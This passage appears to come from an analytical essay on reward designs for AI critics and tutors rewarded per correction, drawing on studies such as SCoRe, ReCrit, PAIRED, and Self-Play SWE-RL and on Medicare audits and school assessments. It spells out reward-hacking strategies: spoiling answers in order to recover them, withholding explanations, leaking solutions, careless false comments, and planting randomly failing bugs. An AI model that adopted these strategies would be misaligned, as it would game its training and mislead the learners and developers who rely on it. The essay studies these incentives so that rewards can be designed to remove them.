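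The final answer matched the one in the objection 69% of the time in a version with no reward for the final answer, and about 40% of the time in versions that rewarded correct rulings. So the model wasn't improving by copying objections more often, but a model could still spoil and repair its own answers without copying anything.

The 32.9% for Gemma came from their own rerun of SCoRe and was about four points below the other trained versions. Their description doesn't make clear whether the progress bonus counted towards the first attempt in this rerun, but the low score is poor evidence of spoiling. The result varied widely between runs, and SCoRe spent half of its training keeping first answers close to the original model's. About 5% of its first answers during training were also in an unreadable format, compared with under 2% for the other methods. There was no such gap on Qwen, where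 SCoRe's first answers were second only to those from self-disagreement. It would still be worth checking whether the unreadable answers were to problems that the model could solve.

Abbasloo and Cheng make a related claim about training that rewards only accuracy. A model gets the same reward whether it keeps a right answer or discards it and finds it again, and they say that models increasingly do the latter. In the run they measured, first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, while the share of right answers that the model gave up after an objection rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. The second measure counts the right answers the model lost, not the ones it recovered. The model had also trained on single answers, so it couldn't have been rewarded for recovering one. The result is better evidence that accuracy training leaves a model easy to talk out of a right answer than that it teaches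 the model to discard right answers in order to recover them.

### ReCrit's higher reward for a correction

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explicitly rewards a model more for correcting a wrong answer than for giving an answer that was right from the start. (This is a different team from the one behind *Stepwise Think-Critique*.) The model answers a science question, receives a comment, and then answers again. The comment challenges the answer, supports it or asks for verification, but never reveals the right answer.

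The model earns 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It loses 1 point for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for remaining wrong. Xu and colleagues consider a correction more informative about how the model responds to criticism, which is reasonable if the first answer is outside the model's control. If the model can choose to get it wrong, spoiling earns more whenever

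s − 0.1(1 − s) > 0.6

where s is again the probability of recovery. This is true when s is above about 64%.

To avoid waiting for slow responses, ReCrit ends a round once three-quarters of the samples have a second answer, and copies the first answer into the second for the rest. This makes spoiling less attractive, because a model could not correct a deliberate mistake in a sample that was cut off. If the cut-off samples were random, spoiling would increase the expected reward only if the model corrected its mistake at least 85% of the time in the other samples.

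Training can alter ReCrit's first answers, because one model writes both answers and training updates all of its parameters. But the reward should have only a small influence on them, because Xu and colleagues want to change how the model responds to a comment and so place the credit mainly on the second answer. The first answer may still receive some direct credit, and even if it receives none, changes made for the second answer can affect it.

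The different methods compare as follows:

| Training method | Right answer kept | Wrong answer corrected | Does the first answer get credit for the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 2 | 11 | No |
| Self-disagreement | Up to 2.4 | Up to 2.4 | Yes |
| Self-disagreement with half a point for the first answer | Up to 1.9 | Up to 2.7 | Yes |
| ReCrit | 0.6 | 1 | At most a little |

Xu and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model and tested each on chemistry, biology and earth science. The smaller model's first answers became slightly less accurate in all three subjects. The largest drop was in chemistry, from 53.5% to 50.5%, or six questions out of 200. The larger model's first answers improved by two percentage points in chemistry and earth science and stayed the same in biology. These changes are too small and inconsistent to suggest that either model was spoiling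 its first answers.

They also added the components of the larger model's training one at a time. Two versions rewarded corrections but did not yet give extra weight to the second answer, so the first answer presumably received more of the credit. These versions averaged 45.9% and 46.1% accuracy on first answers, compared with 45.3% before training. The second version already used the 1.0 and 0.6 weights, so the incentive to spoil the first answer was present, but first-answer accuracy still didn't fall.

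The results don't rule out the milder form of induced error, in which a model benefits from leaving its first answers as bad as they were. After training, the smaller model got 38.8% of its first answers in earth science right, about the same as before, but 58.0% of its final answers. It had apparently gained abilities that it used only after a comment. ReCrit's weights would favour this delay, but a simpler explanation is that training concentrated on the second answer and so mainly improved that one. Part of the gain also came from a separate model that settled the final answer.

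### Holding the first answer still

A developer can make spoiling harder by penalizing the model when its first answers change during training. Kumar and colleagues did this in SCoRe's first stage, though their purpose was to stop the model from settling into one good answer that it never revised. Without that stage, the gain from first to second attempt on MATH was 2.2 points instead of 4.4.

Anchoring offers little protection if the reward for spoiling is large. If the original model solves a problem 99 times in 100 and the trained model learns to get it wrong every time, the KL divergence is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. In SCoRe's first stage on MATH, the penalty is 0.1 times the divergence, or 0.46 points. In the second stage, the multiplier is 0.01 and the penalty is about 0.05 points. A model that spoiled its answer and recovered would gain nine points if the first attempt received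 the bonus, so SCoRe's protection comes mainly from withholding the bonus from that attempt.

A strong enough anchor would stop a model from spoiling its first answers, but it would also stop those answers from improving. SCoRe relaxes the anchor in its second stage so that the model can improve at both attempts. A developer who kept the anchor strong would give up some of the 7.4-point rise on MATH.

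The developer can collect first answers before training, from the original model or another one, and train the model only to correct them, so that it can't earn anything by making them worse. But the model may then learn to correct mistakes it no longer makes and fail to recognise its current ones.

Kumar and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to imitate pairs of wrong and corrected answers. As training went on, the model became better at correcting the fixed set of first answers and worse at correcting its own. In code, a model trained on such pairs repaired 59.8% of a set of another model's faulty programs, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2 points. These models learned by imitation, so the results don't show how much freezing the first answers would weaken self-correction in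 reinforcement learning.

In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues combined first answers from the original model with ones written by the model in training. The model in training can't spoil the original model's answers, and it still gets practice correcting its own. But it could spoil its own answers if a developer let the bonus count towards them.

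## Tutors that can cause the learner's mistakes

Unlike a critic, a tutor acts before the learner's next attempt, so it can make mistakes in that attempt more or less likely. It has less control over mistakes than a model that corrects its own answers, because the learner makes them. But it can choose the tasks, hints and explanations, and over a long course these choices can greatly change how often the learner makes mistakes.

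### Withholding the explanation

Suppose the chess program gives its player 100 positions that all depend on the same pattern, and earns a point for each mistake it corrects. The player gets 40% of the positions wrong until the program explains the pattern, and 10% wrong afterwards. If the program explains the pattern after ten positions, it corrects an average of 13 mistakes, four in the first ten positions and nine in the other 90. If it never explains the pattern, it corrects an average of 40.

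Explaining after n positions yields, on average,

0.4n + 0.1(100 − n) = 10 + 0.3n

corrections, so each position of delay is worth another 0.3 points. After ten positions, the developer would have to offer a bonus of more than 27 points to make the explanation worthwhile. The program doesn't need to say anything false to earn the 40 points. It can name the right move every time and leave out what the moves have in common.

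With a discount factor of 0, the program would lose nothing by explaining the pattern. However, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that training a program to value only immediate reward doesn't always prevent it from learning to work toward later rewards. They studied programs that can improve their results by changing the inputs they will receive, such as a news recommender that makes its users easier to predict.

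In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point immediately and raises it by a full point at the next step. A program trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each copy still trained only on its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better, so they survived and spread.

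A company could unintentionally select tutors in the same way. Suppose it trains ten versions of the chess program with a discount factor of 0, and each month keeps the versions that made the most corrections. A version that happens to explain little will make about 40 corrections per 100 positions, while one that explains early will make about 13. The company will keep the worse teacher, even though no version learned to withhold anything.

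Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that another program got the benefit of whatever it had set up. This nearly eliminated the cooperation in their simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news service. In tutoring, the equivalent would be for learners to change tutors between lessons. A tutor would then gain little by leaving a misunderstanding in place, but it would also get no credit for improvement that took several lessons to appear.

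### Letting a skill lapse

Learners also forget, and a tutor rewarded per correction earns the same reward for correcting a mistake that has returned as for correcting a new one. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) addresses forgetting in a system where one program, the teacher, chooses which tasks another program, the student, practises. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's score on a task since the student last practised it, and it is negative if the score has fallen.

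Rewarding the teacher for the net change in the student's score works like a potential-based reward, so the teacher gains nothing when the student forgets a skill and relearns it. If the score rises from 50 to 80, falls back to 50 and rises to 80 again, the teacher earns 30 points. If the reward counted only the rises, the teacher would earn 60.

When choosing the next task, the teacher favours tasks on which the score is changing quickly in either direction, so the student gets more practice at whatever he is forgetting. Almost all the methods that Matiisen and colleagues tried on addition problems worked better with this rule. But the size of the change, regardless of direction, would be a bad reward for a tutor that plans ahead, because the tutor would earn 90 points in the example, including 30 for letting the score fall.

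Matiisen and colleagues' signed reward can still miss forgetting when the teacher sees a task's score only while the student practises it. The teacher's total then depends on the last recorded score for each task. If the student reaches 80, never practises the task again and slips to 50, the total still includes the 80. Their other version tests every task after each step, which would detect the loss. A human tutor can also keep credit for skills the student has lost if nobody retests old material.

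### Setting tasks the learner will fail

A tutor rewarded for failures might set impossible tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) discusses this problem for a program that designs mazes for another program to learn to navigate. If the designer's reward rises as the learner's score falls, the designer can maximize its reward by walling off the goal, so that the learner fails every time and learns nothing.

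Their method, PAIRED, rewards the designer for regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the learner's score. To estimate the best score, they have a second program attempt the same maze and reward it for outscoring the learner. If reaching the goal is worth one point, the designer earns nothing when both programs fail, as they must if the goal is unreachable, or when both succeed. It earns a point only when the second program reaches the goal and the learner doesn't, so it has to build mazes that are possible but too hard for the learner. As the learner improves, the mazes have to become harder. Learners trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained on random mazes or on mazes from a designer rewarded for their failure.

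Rewarding a tutor for regret, however, would not stop it from withholding an explanation. Suppose a strong player gets all 100 chess positions right. Our player's regret is 40 points if the program never explains the pattern and 13 if it explains after ten positions. The program would earn the same number of points under a per-correction reward. The maze designer did not have to choose whether to explain anything, because it only built the mazes and the learner improved through its own training.

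#### Difficulty that helps the learner

A good tutor also looks for tasks that the learner will find hard. Suppose a coach chooses difficult examples of the same pattern, on which the player goes wrong 60% of the time before the explanation and 30% afterwards. If the coach explains the pattern after ten positions, the player will make about 6 + 27 = 33 mistakes. That is nearly as many as with a tutor who uses ordinary positions and never explains. The difference appears later, when the player faces new positions of ordinary difficulty on his own:

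| What the tutor does | Mistakes in 100 positions | Later error rate without help |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ordinary positions and explains after ten | 13 | 10% |
| Uses harder positions and explains after ten | 33 | 10% |
| Uses ordinary positions and never explains | 40 | 40% |
| Uses harder positions and never explains | 60 | 40% |

The mistakes in the second row are worth making for what the learner learns from them, while those in the last two rows mainly benefit the tutor. An inspector doesn't need to know the tutor's intent to tell them apart, only whether the learner later makes fewer mistakes without help. One learner's result proves little, since even good lessons sometimes fail, but the difference should become clear over many learners.

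### Misleading and partial hints

A tutor can cause mistakes directly by teaching a false rule. If the program's advice raises the player's error rate from 40% to 50%, the expected number of corrections rises from 40 to 50 for every 100 positions. A partial hint can also let a mistake persist. "Look at your king" may save one position without showing the player what to look for in the next.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a chess tutor by reinforcement learning. Each exercise begins with a wrong move from a real player's records. The tutor comments on it, a simulated student chooses a new move, and the tutor's reward depends on how much better the new move is according to a chess engine. The tutor can't earn reward by causing the first mistake, because the player made it before the tutor was involved.

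In one version, the language model GPT-5.4 played the student, and the reward included no check on whether the tutor's comments were true. Competitive chess players rated 71.6% of this tutor's comments free of misleading factual errors, compared with 75.7% before reinforcement learning. The difference is only three of the 74 ratings each tutor received, so it could easily be chance, but Yang and colleagues also report markedly more severe factual errors.

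A third tutor scored 90.5%. It trained with a simulated student based on real players' records, and its reward fell if it misdescribed the board, such as by mentioning a piece that wasn't there. Yang and colleagues credit the better simulated student, but the check on the tutor's descriptions could explain much of the gain in accuracy. A false comment can still lead a student to the right move, so the GPT-5.4 result is at most evidence that a tutor can become careless about the truth when its reward depends only on the student's next move.

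Rewards can also make a tutor correct too little. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes early experiments in which rewards that emphasised friendliness made a tutor for groups of medical students overly agreeable. The tutor sometimes softened or avoided a correction when a student drew a dangerous medical conclusion. It was not rewarded for correcting the error later, but the student was left with the same misunderstanding as if it had been.

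In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to prefer replies that were likely to lead to a correct answer from the student. A tutor could raise that likelihood by asking very easy questions, so they also scored the quality of its teaching. Rewarding correct answers gives the tutor an incentive to prevent mistakes in the student's next reply, even mistakes that would help the student learn.

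### Encouraging dependence

A learner may do well in lessons because the tutor prompts him before every difficult move. If he never learns to notice the difficulty himself, he will keep needing lessons and will probably make a mistake whenever the tutor stays silent. A tutor rewarded per correction can benefit from both the continued lessons and the predictable mistakes.

The clearest evidence about dependence comes from tutors rewarded for the student's success rather than for corrections. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again with the conversation still available, and the tutor's reward increased with how often the student solved it. Other models judged whether the tutor had helped properly or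 given the answer away, and a negative judgment from any of them reduced the reward.

Without the penalty, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor revealed the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. With a penalty of 1.5, the student's success rate rose by 21.2 points, and the tutor revealed the solution in 5.4% of conversations. Tutors with small penalties sometimes gave away the answer in fragments, asking questions such as "2+3=?" until the student had nothing left to work out.

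Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that their simulated student has to solve a new problem that uses the same method with different numbers or a different story. The student can see its own writing from the lesson but not the tutor's words. The tutor therefore gains nothing by stating the answer unless this leads the student to write down reasoning it can reuse.

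This change alone did not stop the tutor from giving solutions away. Without a penalty for doing so, it handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, and the student improved just as much. Macina and colleagues conclude that training doesn't remove a behaviour that isn't penalised. They therefore gave the tutor a fixed penalty whenever a judge found that it had handed over the solution or said something false, including a wrong correction. The penalty for false statements also discourages invented errors and misleading hints, as far as the judge can recognise them.

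Training more than doubled how often the tutor asked the student to justify his reasoning. But it also removed the tutor's habit of gradually reducing its help, for example by setting independent work. Each conversation covered only one problem, so the tutor had no reward for making itself unnecessary later. This shows how a tutor can stop preventing dependence simply because its reward ends too soon, though that falls short of deliberately encouraging dependence.

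#### The same reward over several lessons

Macina and colleagues' reward could encourage a tutor to alternately help and harm a learner if a developer used it over repeated lessons. When the learner improves, the tutor earns the learner's gain divided by the largest gain possible. If the success rate rises from 40% to 70%, the tutor earns 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 points, less a deduction if the conversation was long. When the learner gets worse, the tutor loses only the plain difference, which is 0.3 points for a fall from 70% to 40%. A tutor that raised the success rate in one lesson and lowered it in the next would gain up to 0.2 points, and could then start again. This is a milder form of the bicycle's circling, because the tutor loses some points for the step back, but fewer than it earned for the step forward.

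The tutor couldn't exploit this during training, because every conversation started with the same simulated student, who remembered nothing from earlier ones. In real lessons, the tutor might not have to lower the success rate itself. If the developer retested the learner before each lesson, a skill the learner had forgotten since the last one would lower the starting score, and the tutor could earn the 0.5 points again by reteaching it.

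None of these five studies of language-model tutors documents a tutor causing errors in order to correct them. This is only weak evidence that tutors wouldn't do it, because none of the studies rewarded a tutor per correction. Yang and colleagues set the mistake in advance, and Macina and colleagues' student couldn't carry a bad habit into another lesson. A tutor would gain the most from causing errors in long courses with the same learner, which are also the hardest to simulate. Yang and colleagues leave to future work how students acquire, retain and forget knowledge over many lessons.

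### Lowering the starting score

A tutor rewarded for a student's improvement can gain by marking the entrance test harshly. If he records 50 mistakes when the student made 40, his lessons will appear to have removed ten more mistakes than they did. Macina and colleagues prevented this by measuring the student's starting ability before the tutor had any contact with him. This is harder in schools, which often have to assess their own pupils.

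In England, the government long measured a primary school's progress from its pupils' results at age seven (Key Stage 1) to their results at 11 (Key Stage 2). A school that taught children throughout this period could show more progress if their results at seven were low, while an infant school, which children left at seven, looked better if those results were high. The junior schools that took those children next had to show progress from the infant schools' assessments.

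External markers graded the Key Stage 1 tests until 2003, after which teachers assessed their own pupils. *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015), by FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, found that infant schools reported only slightly higher results than primary schools before the change, but that the gap then widened sharply. Junior schools suspected infant schools of inflating their results, but Datalab concluded from the pattern that primary schools had mostly lowered theirs.

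When infant and junior schools merged into a primary school, the new school had an incentive to report low infant results, and the infant stage came to look less effective. Children in separate infant and junior schools also made about as much progress from age five to 11 as those in primary schools, so it is unlikely that the infant schools were really much better and the junior schools much worse.

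This doesn't mean that teachers cheated. FFT Education Datalab suggests that they stopped giving children the benefit of the doubt, especially when deciding whether to award a high grade. Another, more innocent explanation it offers is that teachers who also taught older children may have had a different idea of what the high grade meant. A merger could change that idea as well as the incentive, so the mergers don't show how much of the difference the incentive caused.

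A randomised trial described in the Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015) tested the effect of the incentive more directly. In the trial, 153 schools gave a test to children aged four and five. The researchers told about half of the schools that the results would help to hold them accountable, and the rest that the results were only for teaching. Average scores were 61.8 in the first group and 64.5 in the second, a difference of 2.7 marks, or 4.2%. This difference could have been due to chance, because the uncertainty was 3.5 marks either way after allowing for the similarity of scores within each school.

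Independent testers later retested 250 of the children. If the accountable schools had marked their pupils too harshly, those pupils should have appeared to catch up by nearly three marks. They gained only 0.6 marks more than the other pupils, which is little evidence of harsh marking, although the sample was too small to rule it out. The test also had no real consequences for the schools, so teachers may have had less reason to lower the scores than they would in practice.

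For *Reception baseline research*, Lynch, Bamforth and Sims (2015) surveyed staff about how they would handle the new baseline. Only a small minority expected to judge children more cautiously, but 27% said they would definitely test children earlier than before, and another 29% said they might. Lynch, Bamforth and Sims interpret this as a possible sign that schools were trying to leave more room for progress. Earlier testing could also make the measure fairer, because a school's progress score misses any teaching done before the test, and a test in the first week would keep that to a minimum.

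Lynch and colleagues also warn that teachers might limit learning opportunities at the start of the year to keep scores low. Unlike harsh marking, which only makes children look less able, this would leave them knowing less, and the school could later take credit for teaching them what it had held back. This would be an induced error, though the survey doesn't report that any school did it.

Nursery World's *DfE scraps baseline as a progress measure* reports that the government later dropped that baseline because schools could choose among three tests whose results weren't comparable, not because anyone had shown that schools were lowering scores. Schools have not had to run the Key Stage 1 assessments since September 2023, and the Department for Education's *Primary school progress measures information for schools and parents* explains that a new reception baseline will replace them as the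 starting point for measuring progress. This removes one reason to mark seven-year-olds harshly, but low scores in a child's first weeks at school will make later progress look better.

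## Reward designs that remove the incentive

### Taking back the fee for a false finding

The smallest change a developer can make to a per-correction reward is to take it back when a correction proves false. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, does this with its recovery auditors, companies that look for past claims it should not have paid in full. The auditors keep a share of the money they recover, but must return that share if a finding proves wrong.

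Medicare's ordinary contractors traditionally received a fixed annual budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*. Congress instead required a contingency fee for recovery auditors, typically a percentage of each overpayment recovered. Critics say the fee encourages auditors to deny claims aggressively. During the trial period, auditors had to return the fee if they lost the first appeal against a finding but kept it if they lost only at a later stage, according to *Audits* (2010), a report from AAPC, an organisation for medical coders. In the national programme, auditors have to return the fee if the hospital or other provider wins at any stage, according to *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting*, testimony from GAO, the audit office of Congress.

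A refund cancels the reward for a false finding but adds no penalty. Suppose an auditor's fee is 15%, the rate AAPC uses as an example. Denying a $1,000 claim then earns $150. Providers appealed 30.7% of overpayment findings in the 2013 fiscal year, according to Snell, in *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*. If they appealed false findings at that rate and always won, a false finding would still earn the auditor about $104 on average, before the cost of the review. To reduce this to zero, Medicare would have to charge about $340 for each lost appeal on top of the refund. Providers probably appeal false findings more often than sound ones, so a smaller charge might be enough.

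Medicare offers auditors a small reward for accuracy. AAPC describes a contract under which auditors should lose fewer than 10% of first appeals, and their fee rises by 0.1 percentage points for each percentage point below that. For an auditor that recovers $100 million, each point below 10% adds $100,000 to a basic fee of $15 million. If the auditor had to give up more than about $670,000 in recoveries to gain a point, it would earn more by keeping the doubtful findings. Some successful appeals also don't count against the auditor.

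Providers won 18.1% of the claims they appealed in 2013, or roughly 9% of all overpayment findings that year. For hospital claims under Part A of Medicare, the share overturned rose from 22% in 2015 to 38% in 2016, according to HFMA (2018), an association for healthcare finance staff. These rates don't measure how many of the auditors' findings were wrong, since providers choose which ones to contest and may leave wrong ones unchallenged.

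The programme has saved money. Auditors corrected $3.75 billion in improper payments in 2013, including $102.4 million that Medicare had underpaid. LaPointe reports that the net return, after operating expenses and the cost of appeals, fell from about $1.6 billion in 2014 to $142 million in 2015. HFMA puts the amount returned in 2016 at $214 million. But a wrongly denied claim counts as a saving if nobody appeals. The totals also leave out what providers spend on disputes and any savings from overpayments they avoid because they expect an audit.

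A percentage fee discourages nitpicks, because a $20 overpayment earns the auditor only $3. It doesn't discourage induced errors, but auditors have little opportunity to cause them, since providers write the claims. Auditors still gain when the same billing mistakes continue, so someone else needs to prevent them. *Recovery Auditing in Medicare for Fiscal Year 2016*, a report from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes how the ordinary contractors acted to correct weaknesses that the auditors had identified.

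Refunds work only if the person accused of an error notices that the accusation is false and contests it. Hospitals can do this, although HFMA reports complaints that the programme holds their money for long periods. A chess player who is persuaded that his sound move was a blunder will not appeal, so a tutor whose only penalty was a refund could keep almost every reward for an invented error.

### Rewarding advice that improves the work

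A developer can also reward a critic for the results of following its advice. This is useful because a critic can judge work accurately and still give poor advice. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found this in *RefCritic* when they trained a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to imitate about 10,000 critiques by a larger model. On problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, the training raised the accuracy of its verdicts on answers from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model used the critiques to revise its answers, it solved only 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.4% without any critique. The critiques often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, or located an error without explaining how to fix it.

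Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The critic earns one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. If it correctly rejects an answer, the answering model writes eight revisions, and the critic also earns the fraction of them that are correct. Rejecting a wrong answer therefore earns between one and two points, while accepting a right answer earns one.

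These rewards make the critic slightly more willing to reject an answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong and s the share of revisions that would succeed. The expected reward is p(1 + s) for rejecting and 1 − p for accepting, so rejecting is better when p is above 1/(2 + s). This threshold is 50% if no revision would succeed and 33% if all of them would. Even so, a critic that invents a fault in a correct answer forgoes the point it would have earned by accepting. If it invents a fault in a wrong answer, it still earns the point for the verdict, but the revisions are less likely to succeed, so this design partly substitutes for meta-verification.

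After this training, the model solved 21.2% of the competition problems with the critic's help. An ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its effect, suggests that most of the improvement came from the reward for verdicts. With a critic rewarded only for verdicts, the model solved 18.5% of the problems, and 19.6% after further training of the same kind. The reward for successful revisions therefore added only 1.6 points, and 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other sets of problems.

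#### Why Critique-RL rewards verdicts separately

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried to train a critic without rewarding its verdicts at all. Their critic comments on an answer by another model, which stays fixed during training and then revises its answer. They compared three rewards:

- One point if the revised answer is right.
- The change in correctness, which is 1 for a wrong answer put right, −1 for a right answer spoiled, and 0 otherwise.
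- One point for a wrong answer put right and 0.2 points for a right answer that stays right.

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. It spoiled fewer right answers but corrected few additional wrong ones. Their similar effects make sense because the critic can't alter the first answer, so subtracting that answer's correctness doesn't change which critique earns the most. The third reward made the critic too aggressive. It corrected more wrong answers but also led the other model to abandon right ones. Under this reward, a critic that spoils five right answers for every wrong one it fixes breaks even.

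None of the rewards taught the critic to judge both right and wrong answers well. A revised answer is a poor measure of the critic's verdict. If the model revising the answer ignores a false objection, the critic is rewarded despite its mistake, and if that model fails to act on a correct objection, the critic earns nothing for being right.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards only right verdicts. The second rewards right revisions, with a smaller reward of 0.2 points for a right verdict and a penalty for drifting away from the critic that the first stage produced. On MATH, a small model solved 36.9% of problems alone and 48.6% with this critic. They also tested versions without some of the parts:

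| Version of the critic | Revised answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Without the first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Without the second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage without the verdict reward or the drift penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% |

Leaving out the first stage lowered the score for revised answers by only one point, perhaps because the second stage still rewarded correct verdicts. Continuing to reward verdicts throughout training may matter more than rewarding them first.

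#### More than one round of advice

Neither critic could gain by causing an error, since another model wrote the first answer and the critic earned its reward for a single round of advice. This could change in a longer exchange. Suppose the first answer is right, and a critic can either leave it alone for two rounds or spoil it in one round and repair it in the next. If later rewards count in full, Xi and colleagues' three rewards would give these totals:

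| Reward in each round | Leaves the answer alone | Spoils and repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Right revision | 2 | 1 |
| Change in correctness | 0 | 0 |
| Extra for corrections | 0.4 | 1 |

A reward for changes in correctness is potential-based, so its total is the same whether the critic spoils a correct answer and then repairs it or leaves it alone. With extra points for corrections, spoiling the answer increases the critic's expected reward if the chance of repairing it is above 40%. Xi and colleagues tested their critic over several rounds but had not trained it with this reward across rounds.

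Nitpicks earn no reward under either method unless they help produce a right answer. The main new problem is that a critic can improve the revision by giving away the solution, as some tutors in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' study did. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that might leak the solution from the examples they used before reinforcement learning, but their rewards don't penalize leaking it.

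### Paying for later performance without help

A tutor gains nothing by giving away an answer if the learner must later solve different problems alone. Suppose an independent examiner tests the chess player on one set of positions before his lessons and a new set four weeks after they end, and the program's reward is the fall in his error rate. As with a potential-based reward, the program gains nothing by inventing mistakes or by causing and repairing them. Nitpicking earns nothing either, and the program has a reason to explain the pattern early and let the player practise without prompts.

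Delaying a tutor's reward weakens it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per lesson, a point earned 20 lessons later is worth 0.12 points now. The developer can set the discount factor to 1 to avoid this, but training then has to identify which of hundreds of comments and exercises led to the reward.

Giving the tutor part of its reward during the course could shorten the wait. As with the Medicare auditors, the tutor could have to return that part if the learner does badly in the final test. The developer would have to base this early reward on something other than corrections, such as an unaided exercise at the end of each lesson. Otherwise, the tutor would still gain from mistakes that disappeared before the test.

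Test results are also noisy. Suppose one tutor's learners finish with an average error rate of 10% and another's with 15%. Suppose also that each learner is tested on 20 positions, and that true error rates among learners of the same tutor have a standard deviation of ten points. Each tutor would need about 50 learners before the five-point difference was twice its standard error, a common minimum for distinguishing a real difference from chance. Training that compares many versions of a tutor would need this many learners for each version. Simulated learners are cheaper, but a tutor could learn to exploit their differences from people.

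It is also hard to attribute the improvement to the tutor, because many other things affect how well a learner does. If the developer assigns learners to tutors at random, these other influences should average out across large groups, and a group with no tutor shows how much learners improve anyway. But when several tutors teach the same learner, comparing complete courses can't separate their contributions.

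The tutor could still teach only what the test covers, or push out learners who would lower the average. Suppose five of ten learners improve by 30 percentage points and the other five don't improve. The average improvement is 15 points, but it rises to 30 if the five who didn't improve leave before the test. The developer can prevent this by counting learners who leave as having made no progress. This is a little unfair to a tutor whose learner moves away, but it removes the reward for discouraging weak learners.

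### Letting someone else set the problems

A developer can keep the reward for corrections but remove the corrector's power to cause errors. In the chess example, a separate engine could play the training games and receive no reward for the player's mistakes. The program that reviews the games could then no longer steer him into knight endings.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a language model to repair software by having it play two roles with separate rewards. As the planter, the model receives working software and breaks it by removing code or undoing old improvements. It also weakens the software's tests so that they no longer reveal the bug. As the repairer, it sees the tests that the planter removed, and earns 1 point if its repair passes all the tests or loses 1 point if it doesn't.

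Automatic checks confirm that the original software passes the tests and that the bug makes some of them fail. They also confirm that every changed file contributes to the bug, by restoring each file alone and checking whether at least one failing test then passes. The planter's reward depends on these checks and on how many attempts at repair succeed, typically out of eight:

| Result | Planter's reward |
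|---|---|
| The bug fails the checks | −1 |
| No repair succeeds | −0.8 |
| One repair succeeds | 0.775 |
| Two succeed | 0.55 |
| Four succeed | 0.1 |
| Seven succeed | −0.575 |
| All eight succeed | −0.8 |

The planter scores highest for a bug that the repairer can fix but rarely fixes. Someone who causes errors and is rewarded for each correction would prefer bugs he could always fix, but the planter loses points for those.

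Wei and colleagues also turn failed repairs into new bugs for the repairer to fix. A repairer that fails on purpose to create more work for itself still scores lower than one that succeeds the first time. It loses a point for the failure and earns at most one for fixing the new bug, for a total of at most zero, while a successful first repair earns 1.

Training raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on one collection of real software problems and 7.8 on another. But a version that rewarded the planter only for passing the checks did almost as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward for difficulty helped much. Wei and colleagues suggest that the success rate over a few repairs is too noisy for the planter to learn from it what makes a good bug. The instructions mattered more. When they told the model only to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line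 changes, and the repairer learned less.

#### How the planter could cheat

The planter might also exploit its reward. Wei and colleagues calculate that, when the repairer gets eight attempts, the planter's reward is highest if each attempt has about a 20% chance of success. The planter could achieve this by adding code that fails at random 80% of the time, then making the program too confusing for the repairer to find the cause. It would collect close to its highest possible reward while the repairer learned nothing. This strategy is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report seeing it. They recommend basing bugs on varied real software and keeping the planter close to its original instructions.

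*SWE-growth* (2026) compares how often a student model and a teacher model repair the planted bugs. In one example, training the planter raised the teacher's success from one attempt in four to all four, while the student repaired the new bug in two of four attempts. If the planter's reward depended on the gap between their success rates, as the maze designer's did in PAIRED, the planter would earn little for code that failed at random, because both models would succeed about equally often.

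Separating the roles also works less well if they share an interest. A company that owned both the chess engine that plays the games and the program that reviews them could still select engines that set traps, if it kept the pairs that produced the most corrections. In tutoring, separation is incomplete anyway, because the reviewing program can withhold explanations.

### Paying only for errors already known

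A developer who knows where the errors are can reward a critic for finding them without having to trust its reports. The developer mixes work with planted errors, and work known to be clean, into the critic's ordinary tasks. The critic earns a point for each planted error it finds and loses points for each false flag in this test work. Its reports on ordinary work go to the user but earn no points.

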